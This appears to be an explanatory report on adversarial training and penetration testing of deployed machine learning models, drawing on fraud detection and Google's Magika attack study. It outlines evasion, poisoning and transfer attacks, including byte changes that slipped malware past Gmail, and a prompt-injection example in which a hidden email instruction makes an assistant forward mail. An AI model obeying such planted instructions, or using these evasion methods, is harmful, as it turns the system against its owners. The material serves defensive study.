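# Adversarial training and black-box penetration testing of deployed machine learning models: what they achieve and when they are worth the cost

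## What are the three approaches, and what do they protect?

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by its developers. To detect fraud, for example, developers train a model on past payments, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the known answers well enough. Banks, antivirus firms and network operators use models called classifiers to sort payments, files and traffic into harmful and harmless. Companies also run language-model agents, which are programs that pass text to a large language model, carry out the actions it proposes (such as a search, a sent message or a database query) and feed the results back to it.

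People are likely to try to make a model produce wrong outputs when they can profit from them. Spam filters were an early target. By 2004 researchers had shown how to alter messages so that simple filters let them through, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general method that also worked on neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, describes both findings.

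An organisation that runs a model under these conditions can harden it by changing the model itself to resist attack. The usual method is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacks against it. The organisation can also pay outsiders to attack the system with permission, in a test of limited time and scope called an engagement. Or it can write a threat model, which describes who would attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. An organisation can do all three, but adversarial training changes only the model, while an engagement and a threat model can also cover everything around it.

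### The model and the system around it

An imaginary bank handles one million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A classifier scores each payment between 0 and 1, and the bank declines payments with a high score and blocks the card. The figures are invented, but the setup follows the description of real fraud detection in *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025). The classifier uses raw features of the payment, such as the amount and the merchant's country, and aggregated features, which summarise the past use of the card and the payment terminal. A payment goes through only if the classifier and a separate set of hand-written rules both accept it, and human investigators look at the most suspicious cases.

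The model is the function that turns features into a score. The system includes the model as well as the rules, the threshold, the investigators, the blocking of cards, the servers, and the staff who retrain the model. A fraudster who gets a low score for a stolen card has evaded the model, but the rest of the system may still prevent or limit the loss. For example, a rule may cap the amount, and an investigator may block the card an hour later. The bank can also lose money when the model works perfectly, such as when someone persuades a call-centre employee to lift the limits on an account.

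In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) distinguish "robustness", a model's own resistance to attack, from "security", the whole process of maintaining, checking and deploying the model. They argue that most companies can manage the risk of attack through security, without paying for a robust model. Banks are among the exceptions they name, because a successful attack on a bank is so profitable.

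### Kinds of attack

Evasion is an attack on a model in use, made by altering its input. The altered input is an adversarial example. Research on images supplied the standard formulation. The attacker turns an input x, whose correct label is y, into a new input A(x) such that

f(A(x)) ≠ y while ‖A(x) − x‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the model and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the analyst assumes the attacker will make. For photographs, a small ε keeps the change invisible to people.

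Card fraudsters have no such need for subtlety. Investigators see only the few payments that the system has already flagged, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, so a fraudulent payment can look very odd as long as it passes the automatic checks. But fraudsters control only some of a payment's features. The same researchers divide these features into those the attacker can choose, such as the amount, those the attacker knows but cannot change, such as the card number, and those the attacker cannot see, such as the history of earlier payments. Training the bank's model to withstand tiny changes in every feature would therefore prepare it for a different attacker from the real one, who can make large changes but only to some features.

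Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. A gang might make strange payments from accounts it owns and never dispute them, so that the model learns the pattern as genuine at the next retraining. The volume of data makes this difficult. A hundred planted payments a day would be 0.01 percent of what the invented bank records. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), written with the payment company Worldline, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues judge poisoning extremely hard in this field for that reason. They add that frequent retraining can still give the newest payments an outsized influence. Outside fraud detection, Vassilev and colleagues record attempts around 2016 to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails.

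In extraction, the attacker takes information out of the model. The attacker can copy the model itself by submitting many inputs, recording the outputs and training a substitute that behaves similarly. Attackers often make a copy so that they can study it at leisure and then plan an evasion of the original. Extraction can also target the training data, for instance by working out whether it included a particular customer's payments.

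A fraud classifier doesn't follow instructions, so prompt injection needs a second example. Suppose the same bank gives its staff an email assistant, a language-model agent that can summarise incoming mail, search the mailbox and send messages. An outsider sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward certain messages to an outside address. If the assistant treats that text as a command, the outsider has used it against its owner without logging in. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on email clients, along with a variant in which the assistant is also told to send copies of the instruction to the user's contacts. The damage depends heavily on the system, because a fraud classifier only returns a number, while an assistant with permission to send mail can do whatever that permission covers.

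### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see. An attacker with white-box access, such as an insider or someone who has stolen the model file, has the model's parameters and inner workings. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two, and a well-informed card fraudster probably has this kind. Lunghi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows roughly how the bank builds its features but not the classifier's parameters, which change over time.

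Security engineers commonly assume the best-informed attacker because they expect secrets to leak. *FRAUD-RLA* rejects that assumption for card fraud, on the grounds that a skilled criminal could perhaps obtain any secret, but seldom cheaply enough to do it at scale.

How hard it is to send queries matters as much as what the attacker knows about the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods evade a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. An attacker can send that many to a public image-recognition service in an afternoon. Against the bank, each query is a payment on a stolen card, and the bank may block the card at any point. A hired tester working on a copy of the bank's model doesn't face this obstacle, though both the tester and the attacker have "black-box access".

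An attacker who can make only a few queries may try a transfer attack, which is developed on a substitute model and then used on the real one. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) altered fraudulent transactions until a logistic regression, a simple fraud model to which the researchers had white-box access, classified them as legitimate. It then tested whether the same transactions would fool a random forest, a very different type of model. Both models were trained on the same dataset, which favours the attacker because labelled fraud records are hard for a criminal to get.

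The evidence on all these attacks relies on two numbers. The first, clean accuracy, is the share of unattacked inputs that the model gets right. If the bank's classifier misses 200 of the day's 1,000 frauds and wrongly stops 2,000 genuine payments, it makes 2,200 errors in a million payments, a clean accuracy of 99.78 percent. A classifier that approved every payment would score higher, at 99.9 percent, but catch no fraud, so a bank has to count missed frauds and false alarms separately. At this volume, losing even a tenth of a percentage point of clean accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions every day.

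Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, and it means little without the number of tries per case. If one kind of fraudulent payment passes 30 percent of the time, an attacker with one try per card succeeds on 30 percent of cards. With ten independent tries per card, the attacker succeeds on 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. A bank can keep the rate at 30 percent without changing the model by blocking each card after its first declined payment.

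An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence or refined through repeated tries against it. For example, a fraudster might notice that the bank now declines large payments at night and move to the afternoon. Defences that look strong against a fixed set of old attacks often fail against adaptive ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite one research team that broke 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each.

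### What each approach delivers

Adversarial training gives the bank a new version of its model to replace the old one. If the training worked, the new version resists attacks like those it trained on. It usually makes somewhat more mistakes on ordinary payments, and it costs more to train.

A penetration test leaves the model unchanged and gives the bank a list of attacks that worked. For example, the list might include payments of a certain size at a certain type of shop, which passed in 12 of 40 attempts. The bank must then decide how to respond, and the remedy may be a new rule or a lower limit, with no training involved.

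A threat model gives the bank a ranked list of threats. People who buy stolen card numbers and vary the amount until a payment goes through would probably come first. A gang that uses malware on customers' devices to read their payment histories would rank lower, because each attack takes much more work. A thief with the model's parameters might come last. Raff and colleagues rank attacks by their probability times the cost of their consequences. Both factors are estimates, and for rare attacks they can be little better than guesses.

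Research papers often use "threat model" more narrowly, to mean only the access level and perturbation budget that an experiment assumes. A paper can therefore report robustness under a threat model that doesn't match any real attacker of the bank.

### How testing a model differs from testing software

Penetration testing is an established practice that developed around ordinary software. In *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, Harguess and Ward (2025) place it between vulnerability assessment, which scans a system for known weaknesses without exploiting them, and red-teaming, which imitates a real attacker across the whole organisation. In a penetration test, testers exploit weaknesses in selected components within agreed limits, usually on a copy of the system. Harguess and Ward found few standard methods for doing this to machine learning models. Guidance has started to appear. The page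 *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, from the software-security organisation OWASP, lists version 1.0 of a manual for testing generative systems.

The habits of penetration testing carry over badly to machine learning models because the flaws are different in kind. In SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites, a mistake in the code lets text that a visitor types into a form run as a database command. Programmers can correct the mistake with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never executes it. A tester can then repeat the attack to confirm that it no longer works.

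In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the centre's technical director David C argues that no such correction is available for prompt injection. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model marks one part as instructions and the other as material to read. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but the risk may never disappear entirely, so David C advises designers to limit what the model can do if it follows them.

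The bank's classifier has no faulty line of code either. The parameters that produce a wrong score for one payment also produce right scores for thousands of others, so engineers cannot edit out the error. They can retrain the model with that payment included, but this also changes how it scores other payments, so they have to test it again. Language models are harder still to test because their responses can vary by chance. An assistant may ignore a hidden instruction nineteen times and follow it the twentieth, so a tester learns very little from one failed attempt.

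A penetration test can also find ordinary bugs in the system around a model, such as an interface that lets anyone send unlimited queries. A useful list of findings separates these bugs from flaws the model learned, because the bank can patch an ordinary bug permanently but can only make a learned flaw rarer or less harmful.

### Three open questions

An organisation like the bank first has to decide when hardening the model is worthwhile. The 2023 paper by Lunghi and colleagues describes two ways to get this wrong: underrating the threat leaves a bank exposed to the next effective attack, while overrating it causes false alarms and missed ordinary fraud every day. The second question is what an outside test shows about a model whose flaws are learned and partly due to chance. The last is whether threat modelling and testing should come before automated defences, meaning protections that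 a tool or training pipeline applies before anyone has analysed who would attack this system and how. Many organisations start with these defences. The right order depends on how often that analysis would have changed what the organisation bought.

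## How does adversarial training work, and what does it cost in accuracy and computing?

Adversarial training attacks a model before each adjustment of its parameters. The training program alters the examples, within a fixed limit, in whatever way most increases the current model's error, and then adjusts the parameters using the altered examples. The labels stay the same, so the model has to learn that an altered copy of a fraudulent payment is still fraud.

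Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the method as a single objective:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, x is an input, y its correct label and ε the perturbation budget. The model's parameters are θ, and δ is the change that the attacker adds to the input. The size of that change, ‖δ‖, is usually measured as the largest change to any single feature. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. E is the average over all the inputs the model will receive, which training approximates with the examples available. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst change to one input. The outer minimum is the trainer's search for parameters that keep the loss low despite such changes.

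### A linear example

For a linear model, the inner problem can be solved exactly. Suppose a small fraud model multiplies three features by the weights 2, −1 and 3, adds the results and declines any payment with a score above zero. A fraudulent payment with features (0.4, 0.6, 0.1) scores 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the model declines it. If the fraudster can change each feature by up to 0.1, the best plan is to lower the features with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight, which gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.0). The score drops by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6, to −0.1, and the model approves the payment.

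In general, the worst change moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, so it grows with the number of features even though no single feature changes by more than ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain why images are so easy to attack. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 features. If every weight had size 2, changes of 0.1 to each feature could move the score by 614. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 11.

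Training on copies with random noise added is a poor substitute for training on attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two on images of handwritten digits, with one attack attempt per image. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4 percent of the attacked images. Two networks trained with random noise did about as badly, at 86.2 and 90.4 percent. An adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9 percent.

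The linear explanation fits deep networks only loosely, because they are not linear and it assumes that they behave like one linear function between an image and its altered copy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path between the two crosses many linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimated that the images a standard network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in roughly 20. The network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that nearly every picture of something else lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attack better, but even the most robust networks' regions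 had far more dimensions than real photographs do.

### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program searches for a good answer. The standard search is projected gradient descent, which repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

For each pixel, the gradient ∇L gives the direction of change that would raise the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the gradient's size, and α sets how far each pixel moves. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to within that limit.

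Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10, with ten steps of 2/255 each and a budget of 8/255. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. The search begins at a random point in that range, say 97. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel rises by 2 at each step to 107, and the projection then stops it at 108. All the pixels move at once, and the search recalculates the gradient at every step because the image has changed.

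After the tenth step, the program computes the loss on the altered image and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It must then compute a new attack for the next batch of images, because each attack depends on the current parameters.

The method depends on this search coming close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and the clustering is good evidence for this but not proof. They also found that a network needs far more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, because the boundary it has to learn is more complicated.

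### What the extra steps cost

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each attack step adds another pair of passes, so an update with K attack steps needs K + 1 pairs. With ten steps, training takes about 11 times as much computation.

This slightly overstates the computation needed, because an attack step needs gradients for the image but not for the parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues count a full backward pass as two forward passes and a backward pass for the image alone as one. So an ordinary update takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, and an update with ten attack steps takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, or 7.7 times as much. Their own method also compares the model's outputs on clean and altered images, which brings the total to 27 forward passes, nine times as much as an ordinary update.

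The extra computing is needed only for training, and a hardened model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. But an organisation needs the extra computing every time it retrains, and the cost depends on the size of its models. The best networks also need much more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, whereas the strongest model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained used 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. At ten steps per sample, that means about five billion attack steps, while fooling the finished model on one image may take an attacker only a few. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) similarly concludes from large-scale experiments that the work of making an adversarial example often grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, which gives attackers a computing advantage over defenders.

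Using fewer attack steps reduces the computing that adversarial training needs. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single full-size step, which takes about twice as much computing as ordinary training. "Free" adversarial training processes the same batch several times in a row and uses each backward pass to update both the images and the model's parameters. In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter returned to the single step but started it from a random point. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, lists their model at 43.2 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues had reached 46 percent with the slower multi-step method, though against different attacks.

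Single-step training can fail without warning through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against the one-step attack stays high while accuracy against a multi-step attack collapses, sometimes almost to zero. The network's gradient becomes misleading at the point where the single step begins, so the step lands on a harmless input, but a longer search still finds the bad inputs nearby. This is called gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found signs of it in both of the single-step models it examined that were trained with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. Developers can guard against this failure by running a multi-step attack on a small set of held-out images throughout training and stopping if accuracy against it drops.

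Training against weak attacks also fails on text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained text classifiers of several sizes, including spam filters, with the goal that a gradient-guided search of up to 128 iterations would succeed less than 10 percent of the time. No model reached this target when the training attack used random tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of that search.

### Why clean accuracy falls

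In the earliest results, adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on unmodified inputs. It cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' model on ordinary images of handwritten digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. On harder tasks, it usually lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs, and a linear model is enough to explain why.

Suppose a classifier's inputs have 3,072 weak features. Each averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. One such feature is almost useless alone, but a classifier that averages all of them is right about 99.7 percent of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1 can shift every average from +0.05 to −0.05, which cuts the classifier's accuracy to 0.3 percent. Suppose the inputs also have one strong feature, which is right 95 percent of the time and which the attacker cannot reverse.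 A model trained against this attacker has to ignore the weak features and rely on the strong one. This raises its accuracy under attack to 95 percent but lowers its clean accuracy from 99.7 to 95 percent.

In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that the trade-off is inherent rather than a result of poor training, as Bunzel (2026) recounts in *VanillaBench*. The same year Andrew Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help a model predict the label but that tiny changes to the input can disrupt. Adversarial training reduces the influence of these features on the model's output. How much this lowers accuracy depends on how much of a dataset's useful information is fragile, which may be why the digits showed no loss.

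RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well image classifiers do on both measures. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a set of four white-box and black-box attacks, and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. The leaderboard doesn't show how accurate an ordinary model would be, so Bunzel added that comparison for all 186 of its robust models. The table gives the leading entry in each category as of July 2026, in percent. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000.

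| Dataset and budget | Best ordinary model, clean | Leading robust model, clean | Leading robust model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 99.5 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total (Euclidean length) | 99.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 96.1 | 75.1 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 91.0 | 78.8 | 62.1 |

The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. All four leading models come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a filter to adversarially trained models to suppress small variations in their internal features. The attacks still fool the model in the first row on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

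The gap between the first two columns overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often use better architectures. Averaged over all the robust models, the gap on CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel budget is 12.0 points against the best ordinary model but 7.6 against an ordinary model of the same or similar architecture. On ImageNet the figures are 17.9 and 8.5 points. The comparison is rough because the accuracies were published by different teams and about half of the architecture matches are approximate. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran defended and undefended models themselves and found smaller differences in average clean accuracy, 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on ImageNet. A typical robust image model therefore seems to lose about four to nine points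 of accuracy on these two datasets.

Image results are a poor guide to fraud models, however, and classifiers in production have their own record.

### What data and size have recovered

Later models have recovered part of the lost accuracy. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 87.0 percent in 2019 to 91.4 percent in 2024 on CIFAR-10, and from 62.6 to 77.4 percent on ImageNet. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 46 percent for Mądry and colleagues' model in 2017 to 73.7 percent for the large model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, which scored 93.7 percent on clean images. A smaller, ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested scored 94.8 percent on clean images and zero under attack.

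Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far this approach could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, fitted a curve to the results and extended it. They projected that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 percent even with unlimited computing. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

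Part of that ceiling comes from invalid test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. The team judged 727 invalid, because the attack had erased the original object or drawn a convincing picture of something else. If people got every other test image right, their average score would be about 90 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. A budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what some of these small pictures show, and no training method can fix that. The exact figure is uncertain because the only human judges were the three team members.

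Increasing training data or model size without adversarial training helps much less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models and found that ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2 percent, while ten times the model size lowered it by about 13.4 percent. Fine-tuning on attacks improved resistance to some kinds of image change but not others.

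*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports the newest scaling results, which are more encouraging for large models. In its spam-filter experiments, the number of training examples needed to push the attack success rate below 10 percent, again with 128 iterations allowed, fell as N^−0.42, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger needed about 62 percent fewer examples. Each round of training takes more computing in a larger model, so the total computing needed for hardening did not clearly fall, but it was smaller relative to the model's initial training. An organisation that adapts a large existing model may therefore find that hardening takes a modest amount of computing compared with the original training, but a large amount compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

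### What a good score guarantees

If training made the loss at the worst input nearly zero, no change within the budget could fool the model, because the inner maximum covers every such change. Mądry and colleagues present this guarantee as the attraction of the objective. But the guarantee is lost in practice because the search finds a bad input that may not be the worst one. In experiments, adversarially trained models resist the family of attacks they were trained on, but this doesn't prove that no better attack exists.

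Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because new attacks can only lower it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) cites several models that AutoAttack had rated as robust but that had almost no accuracy left under adaptive attacks. RobustBench tries to limit this problem by restricting the kinds of defence it accepts and inviting outsiders to submit stronger attacks. The scores of its current leaders are still open to doubt, since Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their filter masks gradients, and an adaptive attack they designed removed a little of the improvement. The 1.6 points that the filter added on CIFAR-10 are therefore less certain than the 73.7 percent that the underlying model had already reached.

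A model is also less resistant to changes outside the set used in training. If it was trained against small changes to every pixel, it may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few. *Auto-ART* tested ten CIFAR-10 models under several measures of the size of a change and reports an average gap of 23.5 points when taking the worst result.

Certified methods do supply a proof of robustness. In the best-known one, randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, above one half, then no change of Euclidean length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the safe distance is 0.64. The system has to estimate p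 from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 percent. It covers any attack within that distance, including attacks not yet invented, but not larger changes. Smoothing also requires many extra classifications for every prediction, whereas adversarial training adds computation only during training. Fenaux and colleagues consider provable defences often impractical for this kind of reason, and most of the models on RobustBench come without a proof.

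## How well has adversarial training held up in working classifiers?

Adversarial training has protected classifiers well against attacks similar to those used in training, but poorly against others. This weakness doesn't show up in image benchmarks because the attacks are held to the same limit on altering an image as the training examples. Defenders of deployed classifiers have to guess what attackers will do, and the usefulness of the training depends on how accurate that guess is.

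Most of the evidence comes from laboratory copies of classifiers. The fullest account of a system in daily use is *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind at the time, attacked a model that helps Gmail screen attachments, tried six defences and deployed one.

### How Gmail checks an attachment

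Running the most thorough malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail works in stages. A quick scan first looks for signatures, which are patterns that identify known malware. If it finds none, one or more detectors identify the file's type, and Gmail passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs.

One of these detectors is Magika, an open-source neural network from Google. Google says it identifies file types 12 percent better than the earlier rule-based tools, which lets 11 percent more files reach a specialised scanner. Magika sorted files into 113 types at the time of the study, and it reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the start, middle and end.

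Magika identifies a file's type, not whether the file is harmful. But if an attacker can get it to label a malicious PDF as something else, the file may go to a scanner that isn't built to find malicious PDFs. That is much easier than fooling the PDF scanner itself. Magika's developers had stated that they hadn't designed it to withstand attack, and Gmail adopted it because it was more accurate than the alternatives on many file types. Gmail ran the same parameters that Google had published, so anyone who downloaded them had white-box access to one part of Gmail's defences.

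### The attack on Magika

Nasr and colleagues adapted a search method from earlier attacks on language models. The search uses the model's gradient to find the bytes that most influence the label, tries other values for them, keeps the most helpful change and repeats. They ran it on a private copy of Magika, so it used up no attempts against Gmail.

The first test used 1,130 files, ten of each type, and did not require the altered files to still work. Changing five bytes in each was enough to make Magika mislabel 90 percent of the files. Five bytes are about 0.3 percent of what Magika reads, even in a file of several megabytes, which is similar to the relative size of the changes in other adversarial attacks.

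In the second test, the search could change only bytes that the file format leaves free, such as comments in a PDF or the names of files inside a ZIP archive, so that the malicious file would still open. The researchers tried seven common formats, including PDF, Word, Excel and JavaScript. The attack eventually succeeded on all of them, and with a limit of 13 changed bytes it succeeded in 90 percent of cases. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

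The 90 percent figure is for Magika alone. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers also tried to send malware through Gmail to a second account of their own, and found that Gmail applies other rules too. It blocks any attachment whose name ends in ".exe", and seems to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's label. Gmail did deliver a malicious PDF after the researchers removed its extension and altered it to mislead Magika and the older rule-based detectors. Popular antivirus scanners had already missed the original PDF.

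The file still opened in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, because that system can identify a file by its contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to put the extension back. One delivered file proves that it was possible to get malware past Gmail, but it isn't enough to estimate how often this would work. The researchers confirmed that the malware still worked in the files used for this demonstration, but they didn't confirm this for every altered file in the earlier tests.

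### Six attempts at a defence

The natural first step was for Gmail to stop using the published parameters. In their next tests, Nasr and colleagues assumed that Gmail would keep its model private, but that attackers could still read the published code, collect similar files and train substitute models. Attackers would then have to rely on transfer attacks, with one attempt at the real model for each altered file.

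Retraining the model from a different random start cut the success rate of ten-byte changes from 90 to 35 percent. Attackers could recover most of that loss by training several substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Using a different network architecture for the private model made the changes harder to transfer, but training substitutes with varied architectures again helped the attacker. The researchers also tried secretly shifting the positions of the bytes the model looks at. An attacker with thousands of substitutes, each trained on a different guess at those positions, got the success rate above 90 percent.

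Adversarial training was the fourth defence. The program altered up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes of each training file, and the private model trained on both the original and the altered copy. This helped as long as the attacker stayed within the same limit. Beyond it, the attacker's success rate rose to nearly 100 percent. Raising the limit also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99 percent to 97 percent at 10 bytes, which tripled the number mislabelled, and to below 90 percent at 15.

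Malware authors, like card fraudsters, don't need to keep their changes small, since nobody looks at the comments inside a PDF. Nasr and colleagues found that in most common binary formats, an attacker can freely choose more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes. Adversarial training had therefore covered only a small fraction of the changes a real attacker could make, yet it had still made the model too inaccurate to use.

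The experiment used a fairly weak form of adversarial training. The program attacked the published model throughout instead of the one being trained, so the private model was never trained on attacks aimed at its own remaining weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues called this a baseline study and went no further, partly because attackers could train their substitute models in the same way. A more thorough attempt might have preserved more accuracy, but it would still have needed a limit on the number of changed bytes.

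The fifth defence retrained the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. It worked against an attacker who used only the public model but failed against one who trained more substitutes with the same technique.

The defence that Google put into service depends on a secret key. The system divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and puts each block through one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses ten or more rounds. The key determines how the round mixes the bytes in each block. The private model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes, and an attacker without the key can't predict how a change to the file will alter them. One round had little effect on accuracy and took less than a microsecond per file. Accuracy fell sharply as the researchers added rounds, and full encryption would make the model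 far too sensitive to tiny changes in a file.

To test this defence, the researchers trained 512 substitutes with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded about 20 percent of the time. The retrained private model is a fairer comparison than the earlier result of 90 percent for 13 bytes, where the attacker had the model's parameters. Against the retrained model, an attacker with a single substitute succeeded 35 percent of the time with only 10 bytes, and more substitutes raised the rate. By that standard, the AES step is still a large improvement.

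The defence is meant only to stop attackers from gaining an advantage from the published model. It doesn't protect against someone who obtains the key and the private parameters, or someone who can query the real system repeatedly over a long search. If an attacker changes enough bytes, even random values will sometimes cause a wrong label. Nasr and colleagues accepted these gaps because they wanted only to make Magika strong enough that it was no longer the easiest part of Gmail's defences to attack.

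### Training on cheap, unrealistic attacks

Adversarial training failed on Magika mainly because attackers could make larger changes than the training covered. It can also fail because the training uses the wrong kind of attack. Realistic attacks are slow to produce, so developers are tempted to train on unrealistic ones that are faster to produce. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this protects a model against realistic attacks in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*.

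The study compared adversarial training on realistic and unrealistic attacks in three fields. For text, the unrealistic attack swapped letters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", while the realistic one replaced words with synonyms, giving "faintly executed comedy". For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent, the method usually used in adversarial training of image models. It changed features freely and produced impossible records, such as ones whose total bytes did not match the number of connections, while the realistic attack kept such quantities consistent. For Windows malware, the realistic attack edited actual programs and ran each new version in an isolated environment to check that it still worked.

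The table gives the percentage of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly. The botnet row is for Neris, one of three botnets in the study.

| Task | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic | 0 | 100 | 100 |
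| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on unrealistic attacks fully protected the botnet detector because the realistic and unrealistic attacks exploited the same weakness. Both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, a network channel that botnets often use. Once the detector stopped relying on that number, neither attack worked, even though the realistic one could take up to 100 search steps per record. Unrealistic training also reduced ordinary detection less than realistic training did. This was measured by AUC, which shows how well a detector ranks harmful traffic above harmless traffic, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On traffic from another botnet, Virut, the detector's AUC fell from 80.0 to 78.8 with unrealistic training and to 71.9 with realistic training.

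With malware, the two kinds of attack changed a program's features very differently. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how far each attack moved a malicious program's features, relative to the distance to the nearest harmless program. Projected gradient descent moved them 2 percent of that distance, whereas the realistic attack moved them 42 times that distance and in a largely different direction. Training against another attack, which obeyed every constraint the researchers could write down about the features, also gave no benefit. Making four times as many unrealistic examples didn't help either.

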